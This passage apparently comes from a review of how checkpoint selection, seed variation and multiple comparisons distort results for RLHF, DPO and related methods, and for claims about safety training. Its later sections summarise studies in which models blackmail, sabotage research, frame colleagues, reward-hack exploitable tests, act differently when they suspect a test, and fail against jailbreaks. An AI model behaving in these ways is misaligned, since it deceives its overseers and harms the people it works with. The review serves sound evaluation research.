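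Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. With reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score then peaks at 1.79, where the KL divergence is about 20. Now suppose methods A and B both follow this curve, but B's KL divergence grows five times as fast. At an early checkpoint, A has a KL of 2 and a gain of 1.22, while B has a KL of 10 and a gain of 1.71. At a later checkpoint, A has a KL of 20 and a gain of 1.79, while B has a KL of 100 and a gain of only 0.79. B scores higher at the early checkpoint and A at the later one, although both methods have the same gain at any given KL divergence.

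Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain why proxy errors matter more as a model moves away from its starting point. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty, λ·KL, from the reward r to keep the model close to the starting model π₀. The model that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/λ). If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the error multiplies that answer's weight by e^(1/λ). This factor grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, from 2.7 when λ is 1 to about 55 when λ is 0.25.

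### DPO can overshoot too

DPO can also move a model too far from its starting point. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-5.2 then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, and the win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model won. As distance from the starting model increased, the DPO-trained models got better at predicting which of two answers people had preferred in held-out comparisons, but their win rate rose, peaked and then fell.

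The researchers attribute the decline to DPO's fixed data. The recorded comparisons contain little information about the answers a model writes once they differ from those in the data.

This result is more about the strength of regularization than the length of training. Each point on the curve comes from a different setting of β, the DPO hyperparameter that keeps the model near its starting point. For one DPO run, He and colleagues report a peak win rate of 84.7% and a final win rate of 84.4%. With 1,000 answers per test, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so that run shows no real decline.

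With GRPO, the reward and the win rate rose together over the whole range tested, though a weaker penalty might have led to a decline. At small distances, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO for the same KL.

The method that He and colleagues propose, Ultra-DPO, provides a clearer example of decline during training. It adds a second term to DPO, which rewards the model's own fresh answers using preferences the model has already learned. They varied the weight of this term and kept everything else fixed:

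| Weight of the added term | Peak win rate (%) | Final win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain DPO) | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| 0.01 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| 0.03 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| 0.05 | 86.9 | 54.9 |
| 0.10 | 83.1 | 2.2 |

With a weight of 0.05, Ultra-DPO beats plain DPO by 3.8 points at its peak but trails it by 28.2 points at the final checkpoint. The choice of which checkpoint to report therefore determines whether this setting looks better or worse than plain DPO. Someone who can test checkpoints and stop training in time could still use it, but a weight of 0.03 is safer because it gives the best result at both the peak and the final checkpoint.

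### How papers choose the model they report

Reward over-optimization gives researchers a good reason not to pick the checkpoint with the highest reward. They then need another rule, and some published rules rely heavily on judgement.

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, studied whether to train a model on preferences before or after distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate its output). They found that the checkpoints with the highest reward repeated a few nearly identical sentences. For PPO, they therefore chose a checkpoint where the average reward was high but the spread of rewards across answers had not yet dropped sharply. They give no numerical threshold for "high" or "sharply", so another researcher could choose a different checkpoint from the same reward curves. For DPO, they chose the checkpoint with the largest gap between the rewards of accepted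 and rejected answers, a rule that is easy to reproduce.

Both rules address a real failure, and using different ones for PPO and DPO does not harm the paper's main comparison, which is between two orders of training under the same algorithm. But a visual rule lets a researcher's expectations influence the choice of checkpoint. Setting a numerical threshold in advance or asking someone to choose from unlabelled curves would prevent this.

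Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead report the best run of a hyperparameter sweep. They trained models to give safe answers (on a dataset called BeaverTails) and to summarize Reddit posts, and recorded the highest reward gain each run reached within a fixed range of distances. The best run is therefore a maximum over checkpoints as well as settings. The medians below come from their full list of runs:

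| Task and method | Runs | Median run | Best run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe answers, GRPO | 13 | 2.07 | 2.12 |
| Safe answers, PPO | 13 | 1.70 | 2.08 |
| Safe answers, DPO | 18 | 1.36 | 1.69 |
| Summaries, GRPO | 15 | 0.253 | 0.282 |
| Summaries, PPO | 15 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Summaries, DPO | 18 | 0.194 | 0.218 |

GRPO and PPO are almost tied on safe answers if we compare their best runs, but GRPO is far ahead if we compare typical runs. PPO can do nearly as well, but it needs more careful tuning. On summaries, the researchers left PPO's two highest runs out of their main chart because they were noisy, which lowers PPO's best score to 0.187. Five GRPO runs with the same four settings had gains between 0.249 and 0.277, so some of the differences between settings may be chance.

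Choosing the best run does not weaken the paper's main conclusion that all three methods fall short of a theoretical limit. For safe answers, that limit is 2.76, and even the best run reached only 2.12.

The researchers also trained PPO and GRPO with five seeds each and measured the area under the curve of reward against KL. PPO had the larger area, 5.0 to 4.1 on safe answers and 2.2 to 1.7 on summaries, although GRPO had the higher peaks. This probably does not show that PPO is better, because a method can get a larger area just by moving further from the starting model. PPO's area on summaries seems to include points beyond the KL range used for the peak scores, since a gain of 0.214 across that whole range would give an area of only 1.7.

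### When the judge changes

He and colleagues tested DPO and GRPO with more than one judge. One was Skywork, a reward model not used in the training. GPT-5.2 again judged the responses to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training data and measure | DPO | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF, GPT-5.2 win rate | 84.3% | 81.6% |
| HH-RLHF, Skywork score | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 69.1% | 74.2% |
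| HelpSteer3, GPT-5.2 win rate | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| HelpSteer3, Skywork score | 20.5 | 19.3 |

On HH-RLHF, DPO does better when GPT-5.2 is the judge, but GRPO gets the higher Skywork score. The 2.7-point difference in win rate is also weak evidence, because each method had only three runs and GRPO's runs varied by 1.9 points (p ≈ 0.13). These results do not support a general ranking of DPO and GRPO.

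Ultra-DPO leads both methods in all five rows, and its 3.5-point lead over DPO in the first row is several times the spread between runs. However, its developers tried 100 combinations of settings for Ultra-DPO and only 24 for DPO. If all the settings were equally good and each score had an error of 1.2 points, the larger search would add only about 0.7 points to Ultra-DPO's lead over DPO.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers and a judge labels pairs of them for training. The same judge also compared the finished model with the starting model. With DeBERTa, a small and relatively weak judge, win rates often exceeded 90% while average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points, so the win rates alone would have made training look very successful.

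The study mainly tested whether choosing informative pairs for labelling works better than choosing them at random. The "active" method selected prompts where the model was uncertain, then pairs of answers that the model itself rated very differently. It did not consistently improve win rate under any judge, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

Active selection may have prevented some collapses. When the researchers used a judge called Beaver to train Gemma-2B to avoid harmful answers, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between seeds. With active selection, it rose by an average of 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A few collapsed runs probably explain the random-selection result, since one loss of 28 points and two runs with no change would give almost the same average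 and spread. The pattern was similar with DeBERTa but much weaker for the two other models in this comparison.

### One judge to choose and to grade

If the same AI judge selects the checkpoint and grades it, the judge will tend to overrate that checkpoint even on new prompts, because new prompts do not remove the judge's systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers.

Suppose that true quality varies between checkpoints with standard deviation s, the judge's systematic error varies with standard deviation b, and each score also has a random error e from the choice of prompts. If these are independent and normally distributed, the expected overstatement on new prompts is

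k(K) · b² / √(s² + b² + e²)

where k(K) is again the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. With 20 checkpoints and all three standard deviations at 3 points, the overstatement is 3.2 points. Using so many prompts that e is close to zero raises it to 4.0 points. The extra prompts do lead to a better checkpoint, but they also make the selection follow the judge's errors more closely.

A second judge removes this bias only if its errors are unrelated to the first judge's. If the two judges' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, half the overstatement remains. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a similar result for training against the average of several reward models. Averaging cancels the models' independent errors but leaves the errors they share, and reward models built from the same base model are likely to share some.

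Training against the judge adds a further bias, because every update pushes the model towards answers that the judge overrates. In the comparison by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, PPO and GRPO trained on the reward model that graded them, while DPO trained only on preference pairs, so part of DPO's deficit may reflect the choice of judge. Researchers could directly measure the effect of reusing a judge by letting it choose the checkpoints and asking people to grade both the chosen and the rejected ones.

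### Twenty versions of DPO

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods using the same code, training data and tests. In the largest experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and each of 19 variants, using five seeds per method, and tested all 100 trained models on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K.

For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, DPO minimizes

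−log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The variants change parts of this formula. IPO uses a squared error, for example, and SimPO drops the starting model π₀ and divides each log-probability by the length of the answer. ORPO also drops π₀ and adds ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers.

No variant was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.8%. The intervals below come from the published averages and standard deviations, without any correction for the number of comparisons:

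| Variant | Average (%) | Difference from DPO | 95% interval | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.8 to 6.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | −0.2 to 5.4 | 0.061 |
| Hinge | 49.9 | +0.1 | −3.3 to 3.5 | 0.94 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | −14.7 to −8.3 | below 0.0001 |

ORPO's lead of 4.12 points over DPO would count as significant if Li had compared only those two methods. But Li compared 19 methods with DPO. If all 20 methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 62% chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05.

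Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A difference then counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/19, or 0.0026. ORPO's p-value of 0.013 is about five times that limit. The correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the comparisons are not independent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Under it, SimPO's is still the only significant difference.

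### Why this does not prove equality

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. At the corrected threshold, the interval for ORPO's lead over DPO runs from about −2 to 10 points, so ORPO could be slightly worse or much better. Its lead is probably somewhat inflated, because ORPO had the highest average of the 20 methods.

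Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but the power is only about 20% without the correction and 2% with it. At the corrected threshold, five runs per method can reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 standard deviations or more, which is roughly 7 points if the standard deviation between runs is 2 points.

To show that two methods are practically equal, a team has to choose a margin it considers negligible and show that the whole interval for their difference lies inside it. The Hinge variant differs from DPO by only 0.1 points, but the interval extends more than 3 points in each direction. If the methods were equal, showing this to within 1 point would take about 90 runs of each.

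SimPO's poor result may be mostly due to tuning. Li used β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5, and describes the variants' settings as published defaults. With these values, SimPO reaches its margin only if the average log-probability per token is 5 units higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one, which is a very large gap. He et al. searched values of β from 0.5 to 2.5 for SimPO, and their tuned version came within 1.4 points of DPO on HH-RLHF.

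### Seeds that changed nothing

Li also found that many runs with different seeds were identical. DPO, for example, scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. Li's code did not pass the run's seed to the component that shuffles the training data, so that component always used seed 0.

The bug affected at least some of the 100 variant runs. According to the paper's appendix, 12 of the 20 variants ended training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds. Yet the variants' standard deviations in the results table range from 0.6 to 5.1 points. Identical models should get identical scores on this test, because each model always chose its most probable next word.

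The paper does not explain this contradiction. After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods at this model size with three seeds each, but did not report a corrected 100-run experiment. SimPO's average in the variant table, 38.2%, is close to its corrected average of 38.7% and well below its original score of 43.4%. This weakly suggests that at least some accuracies in the table came from runs with working seeds.

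The uncertainty matters because the result for ORPO depends on how much DPO varies. DPO's standard deviation is 2.3 points in the variant table but only about 0.7 in the corrected runs. With the smaller value, ORPO's lead would easily pass the corrected threshold. The corrected runs also give some evidence that the variants really differ. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and all three IPO runs scored higher than all three DPO runs (p is about 0.01). Three runs per method are too few to settle the question, but these results do not fit Li's estimate that the choice of loss function changes the score by only about 1 point.

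### Other model sizes and other tests

Li also compared several methods, including supervised fine-tuning (training directly on correct solutions), on models of different sizes. The strict score counts an answer only if it is in the required format, while the flexible score accepts other formats. The 1.5-billion-parameter column contains the corrected runs.

| Method | 0.5 billion, strict | 1.5 billion, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, flexible |
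| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO goes from last place on the smaller models to first on the largest. Li concludes that rankings on small models do not predict rankings on larger ones. Part of this reversal comes from the answer format, because SimPO falls to fourth place under flexible scoring. Supervised fine-tuning is last on the 7-billion-parameter model under both scoring methods, so its fall to last place does not depend on the format.

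The evidence for the largest model is also weak. Li did not rerun these models after fixing the seed bug, and the paper reports no variation between seeds for any of them, so each score has to be treated as a single training run. With 1,319 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, and SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO could easily be due to chance.

The best-supported difference in the study is between DPO and a version of GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. GRPO averaged 58.0% on GSM8K, 8.9 points more than DPO, and both methods varied by less than 1 point between corrected runs. GRPO used about eight times as much computing time. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, the two scored 26.6% and 26.5%. All the training used GSM8K problems, so GRPO's advantage on GSM8K may largely reflect skill at that kind of question and its answer format.

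Li tested only Qwen2.5 models, and the preference pairs came from the models' own answers to mathematics problems, not from human judgements. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher et al., 2025) is a much larger comparison that covers a wider range of tasks, rewards and hyperparameters. According to Li, it includes 3,500 runs of 17 algorithms, or about 200 runs each, but only one model size. It can therefore show whether a ranking depends on the task or the settings, but not whether it depends on model size.

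## How do these practices distort claims about safety training?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, be honest and accept human oversight. When they claim that a released model behaves well, they need a fresh test of that checkpoint to support the claim. They need to repeat the training to show that a technique reliably produces models that behave well.

### The checkpoint with the fewest failures

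Suppose a team saves 10 checkpoints, and each gives a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous prompts. The team tests each checkpoint on 200 prompts and releases the one with the fewest failures. A checkpoint fails 4 times on average, but the lowest of the ten counts averages 1.3. On average, the team would report a failure rate of 0.65%, about a third of the true rate, for a model that is no safer than the other nine.

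The bias depends on how rare failures are:

| True failure rate | Average failures in 200 prompts | Average of the lowest count among 10 checkpoints | Chance that at least one checkpoint never fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20 | about 14 | almost 0% |
| 2% | 4 | 1.3 | 16% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

When failures are rare, the error is small in percentage points but large relative to the true failure rate. If the true rate were 0.5%, the team would nearly always report zero failures, even though a million such prompts would produce about 5,000 harmful answers.

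A perfect score is also weaker evidence when the checkpoint was selected for its score. If a checkpoint chosen in advance has no failures on 200 prompts, the team can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1.5%. A checkpoint that fails 1.5% of the time has a 5% chance of a perfect score, but with ten such checkpoints, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 40%. To claim a failure rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, the team would need about 3,000 fresh prompts without a failure.

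Teams also want the model to stay useful, since a model that refused everything would pass any test of refusals. Suppose they add a safety score to a usefulness score, each with an independent standard error of 1 point, and pick the checkpoint with the highest total from ten equally good ones. That checkpoint's two scores will each be about 1.1 points too high on average, so it will seem both safer and more useful than the others.

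Reusing an audit has a similar effect. Suppose a company releases a model only if it fails at most once on 200 audit prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 2% passes about 9% of the time. If the company retrains after each failed audit without changing the true failure rate, there is a 61% chance that at least one of ten versions passes.

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and the bias would be smaller if the checkpoints' errors were correlated. None of the studies discussed below compares a developer's published safety score with a fresh test of the selected checkpoint, so the size of this bias in released models is unknown. But researchers have measured how safety results change with the test questions, the stopping point and the training run.

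### Training on cases like the test

A safety score can also mislead when nobody has picked a lucky checkpoint. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which the assistant behaved well, the rate fell to 15%. When the training answers included more ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%.

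The 3% may be slightly too low because it comes from the best of several versions of the training answers, but that cannot explain a drop from 22%, so the improvement on these dilemmas was real. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, improved the test score just as much and gave better results on a broader audit.

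Narrow generalization is a separate problem from checkpoint selection and needs a different check. Testing on new dilemmas of the same kind would show whether a checkpoint had scored well by luck, but a model trained on such dilemmas would probably pass. Only a different kind of test can show whether the improvement extends further. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test distribution makes misalignment harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

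Testing only what a model says about its values can miss a change in its behaviour. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. They then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the training decisions with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, however, both versions endorsed the charter about equally. A claim that training on such documents works therefore has to specify the later training as well as the number of runs.

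### When the checkpoint changes the conclusion

Olmo 3's developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training, so outsiders can follow a safety-relevant behaviour over time. Researchers measured one such behaviour, evaluation awareness, as the share of answers whose written reasoning mentions that the prompt may be a test. They gave the checkpoints 444 harmful prompts from five benchmarks, with eight answers per prompt. The share was about 1% at the end of pretraining, rose substantially with supervised training, dropped sharply after DPO and rose again during RLVR. In Olmo 3.1, an extended version, it grew by about half on average between steps 50 and 2,300 of RLVR. Many of the smaller fluctuations coincided across the benchmarks, so they were probably not just test noise.

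Evaluation awareness matters because models refuse more often in answers that mention a test. In an earlier study of open models, about 3% to 6% of answers mentioned a test, and those answers were 3 to 18 percentage points more likely to be refusals. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 1 point, which is small for most comparisons but large if the published failure rate is 2%. Picking the checkpoint with the fewest failures could therefore favour one that more often treats prompts as tests. This is an inference, since the Olmo experiment did not select checkpoints.

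The choice of checkpoint matters much more in research on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the two versions were about equally well aligned until step 8 of 40, by which point the insecure-code version had already learned 93% of the coding task. After that, its alignment fell sharply. A paper reporting a single checkpoint from this run could therefore find no emergent misalignment or a strong effect, depending on whether it chose step 8 or the last step.

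Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping early as a remedy. In each of the seven runs that showed the effect, they looked for the latest checkpoint without a statistically significant decline in alignment. These checkpoints retained 93% of the task performance on average. But they used the same benchmark to select the checkpoints and to certify them as safe, and the absence of a significant decline does not prove that a checkpoint is safe. With fewer test prompts, a decline would have to be larger to count as significant, so later and possibly worse checkpoints would pass.

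Two of their results show why each run needs its own fresh test. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a stopping point taken from the first run would have been too late for the second. In a run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, step 36 was safe on the alignment benchmark, but on TruthfulQA, a separate test of truthfulness, training would have had to stop at about step 3. These experiments do not show that the selected models are safe in general, though stopping early may well be a sound idea.

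### Stopping with labels nobody would have

A stopping rule can also depend on information that would be missing in the situation a study is meant to represent. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they trained strong models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by weaker ones, which were often wrong. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

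PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 50%.

When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the peak would help, but finding the peak requires true labels. The experiment represents a future in which there may be no supervisors who can judge the stronger system's work correctly, so those labels may not be available.

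The researchers call stopping on true labels "cheating" and say it is not a valid method. They report its benefit to show how much the student had overfitted to the weak labels. Stopping on true labels added about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling. On a set of language tasks, it added 15 points over the final checkpoint and 10 points over stopping on weak labels, which is a legitimate rule.

Burns and colleagues do not use true labels for stopping in their main results. Training on the language tasks stopped according to accuracy on held-out weak labels, and the chess and reward-modelling runs had no early stopping. The exception is a reward-modelling result that combines true-label stopping with extra training on the text of the conversations, and reaches a PGR of 30% to 40%, compared with roughly 10% by default. They present it as an illustration of what ideal stopping could achieve,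 so it would be wrong to quote it as the result of weak supervision alone.

PGR also magnifies test noise. In the example above, a 1-point error in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 5 points. The researchers acknowledge that noisy tests may make their best accuracies slightly too high.

Later work supports the general point about overtraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that in one setting with plentiful data, a student can outperform its supervisor with early stopping, although this is not strictly required there.

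*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) combines theory with language model experiments and also advises against excessive training on weak labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reuses OpenAI's code and default settings with Qwen models, so the setup is not limited to GPT-4. The estimates of 5 to 15 points still come from the original experiments.

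### Demonstrations of misbehaviour

Researchers who want to demonstrate misbehaviour have the opposite incentive, and may feature the run, checkpoint or questions where it was strongest. A single genuine example chosen this way shows that the misbehaviour can happen, but not how often.

The original study of emergent misalignment (Betley et al., 2025) is best known for a GPT-4o model that gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, that figure comes from eight questions selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The eight questions may really provoke more misaligned answers, so the 20% is not necessarily due to chance, but it is not the rate for typical questions.

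Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with their own, larger set of prompts. But among the 12 open models, only two showed a significant effect with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. In those three models, the effect went in the same direction with both seeds, so some of the inconsistency may come from imprecise measurement. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced the effect, but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data.

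Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) are unusually clear about what they selected in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their team at the UK AI Security Institute trained models on programming tasks with exploitable tests to see whether learning to cheat (reward hacking) would lead to broader misbehaviour. For most runs, they manually picked a checkpoint just after cheating peaked. They also say that they hand-picked the sample transcripts and that the run in their opening chart is one of the most misaligned. Because they chose checkpoints by the amount of cheating rather than misbehaviour, the effect of this selection on the misbehaviour scores is indirect and hard to estimate.

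The featured model, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of trials of one test. A second seed did so in 39%. Across all six tests, the two models misbehaved an average of 12.8% and 10.0% of the time, and the framing test contributed 10.8 of the first model's 12.8 points. A writer could therefore describe the same model as misbehaving 65% or 13% of the time. Golechha and colleagues publish both seeds and fairly conclude that the misalignment was inconsistent across runs.

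### How much does safety vary between training runs?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 repeat the training, as a claim about a technique requires. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination. In the setting where seeds differed most, out of many, a model fulfilled 73% of 440 unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. The typical gap was smaller. The main finding, that training on harmless data made the models less safe, held in every combination.

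Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested a proposed safety technique meant to let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks without becoming misaligned in other ways. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. When questioned, the model seemed to have adopted this belief. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents.

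The two ranges do not overlap. If the documents made no difference, a split this clean would have a probability of 0.008. Jose and Stastny averaged final checkpoints, so they did not pick a favourable moment in each run. The error bars in their main chart pool test answers from all the runs, which can understate the variation between runs, but the paper also reports each run's score, along with intervals based on the runs.

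Repeating runs in one setup does not show whether a technique works in others. Jose and Stastny found that inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, prevented the broader misalignment. They note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it. The two teams used different models and training tasks, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

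Many studies still train each model once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one seed each, and acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates leave out much of the variation between training runs. Retraining every model with several seeds was too expensive for *SHARD* (2026), a safety-training method, so the researchers generated new answers five times from the same trained models. They say this does not replace retraining.

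Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes and gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, producing 150 models with a billion parameters each. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse about 3,200 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

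The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in average vulnerability, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. Comparing one model from each of two recipes ranked the recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages 23.4% of the time. A single model's score estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.4 points, about as large as the typical differences between recipes. By the power formula used earlier for training runs, reliably detecting a 3.5-point difference would take about 15 separately pretrained models per recipe.

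The variation also affects which attacks work. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the most effective in 67% of comparisons when only the safety-training seed changed, but in only 27% when the pretraining run changed. Chang and colleagues compared models on their weakest prompts by selecting those prompts using half of each model's answers and scoring the model on the other half, which avoids the winner's curse.

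These models are small, and their safety training used supervised learning and DPO without a further reinforcement learning stage, so the percentages may not carry over to the largest models. The three variance shares are also imprecise. Still, they suggest that repeating only the safety training can make results look more reliable than they are. In this experiment, a team that ran many safety-training seeds on one pretrained model would have missed nearly two thirds of the variation between models built from the same recipe.

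## Which reporting methods help, and what do they cost?

Each reporting method corrects only some errors. Running more seeds does not remove the bias from reporting a maximum, and a fresh test of one checkpoint does not show how much training runs vary.

| Problem | Remedy | Extra cost | What the remedy leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs differ by chance | More runs of every method | A full training run each time | Bias from reporting a maximum |
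| The chosen checkpoint's score is too high | One test on unused episodes | A few hundred episodes | Variation between runs |
| Test scores are noisy | More episodes or questions | Testing time | Variation between runs |
| One method had more tuning | Equal searches, then new runs | A search for every baseline | Developers' experience with their own method |
| The tasks may be unusual | More varied tasks | Training runs on each new task | Differences between tests and real use |

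Extra training runs usually take more compute than any other remedy. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that most of its 2-point gains were measured on too few runs to be defensible.

### The interquartile mean

Benchmarks often have dozens of tasks but only three to ten runs per task. Agarwal and colleagues recommend several tools for this situation, and a small invented example can show how they work. Two methods have three runs each on four tasks, with scores rescaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the target level:

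| Task | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.00, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 |

Method A's interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of its 12 pooled scores, excluding the lowest three and the highest three. The remaining scores are 0.15, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, so the IQM is 0.525. Method B's IQM is 0.50.

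The IQM is a compromise between the mean and the median. On Atari, one or two games can dominate the mean. Two algorithms scored above 50 on James Bond, where 1 is human level, and a score of 50 on one of 55 games adds 0.9 to the mean. The median can hide failures, because an algorithm could score zero on nearly half of the games without lowering it. The IQM is also much less biased than the median when there are few runs. Between 3 and 100 runs, SPR's expected median differed by 0.05 and its expected IQM by 0.006.

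### A bootstrap interval for the IQM

A single IQM gives no idea of how much the result would change with new runs. Agarwal and colleagues estimate this with a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task, draw three scores at random from that task's three scores, allowing repeats.
2. Calculate the IQM of the 12 scores drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the resulting IQMs.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

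"Stratified" means the draws stay within each task, so every resample contains all four tasks. For method A, one resample might be 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 on task 1; 0.40, 0.40, 0.60 on task 2; 0.00, 0.00, 0.80 on task 3; and 0.90, 0.90, 1.00 on task 4, which gives an IQM of 0.417.

This example is small enough that all 531,441 possible resamples can be counted. The 95% interval is 0.31 to 0.67 for method A and 0.47 to 0.53 for method B. Method A's interval is wide mainly because of its failed run on task 3. About 30% of the resamples leave that run out, and about 4% include it three times.

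Two methods can differ even when their intervals overlap. A better check is to calculate their difference in each resample and find the interval for those differences. With five runs per game, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a version of DrQ with standard test settings improved on DER's median by 0.01 to 0.21, an interval that excludes zero.

### When the interval is too narrow

With three runs per task, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow. Resamples can't include a kind of failure that didn't occur in the original runs, and the bootstrap also understates ordinary variation. For an average of n runs, the bootstrap standard deviation is √((n − 1)/n) times the usual standard error, which makes it 18% too small with three runs and 5% too small with ten.

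Agarwal and colleagues checked their confidence intervals against 200 runs of DER. Intervals for the IQM over all 26 games worked well with about ten runs per game. Intervals for single games were much less reliable, and for many games they missed the true average too often even with 30 runs. A benchmark can therefore support a claim about overall performance without supporting one about any particular game.

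Readers cannot tell from a narrow interval alone whether it is wrong. On two tasks in *CRAX*, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 did not.

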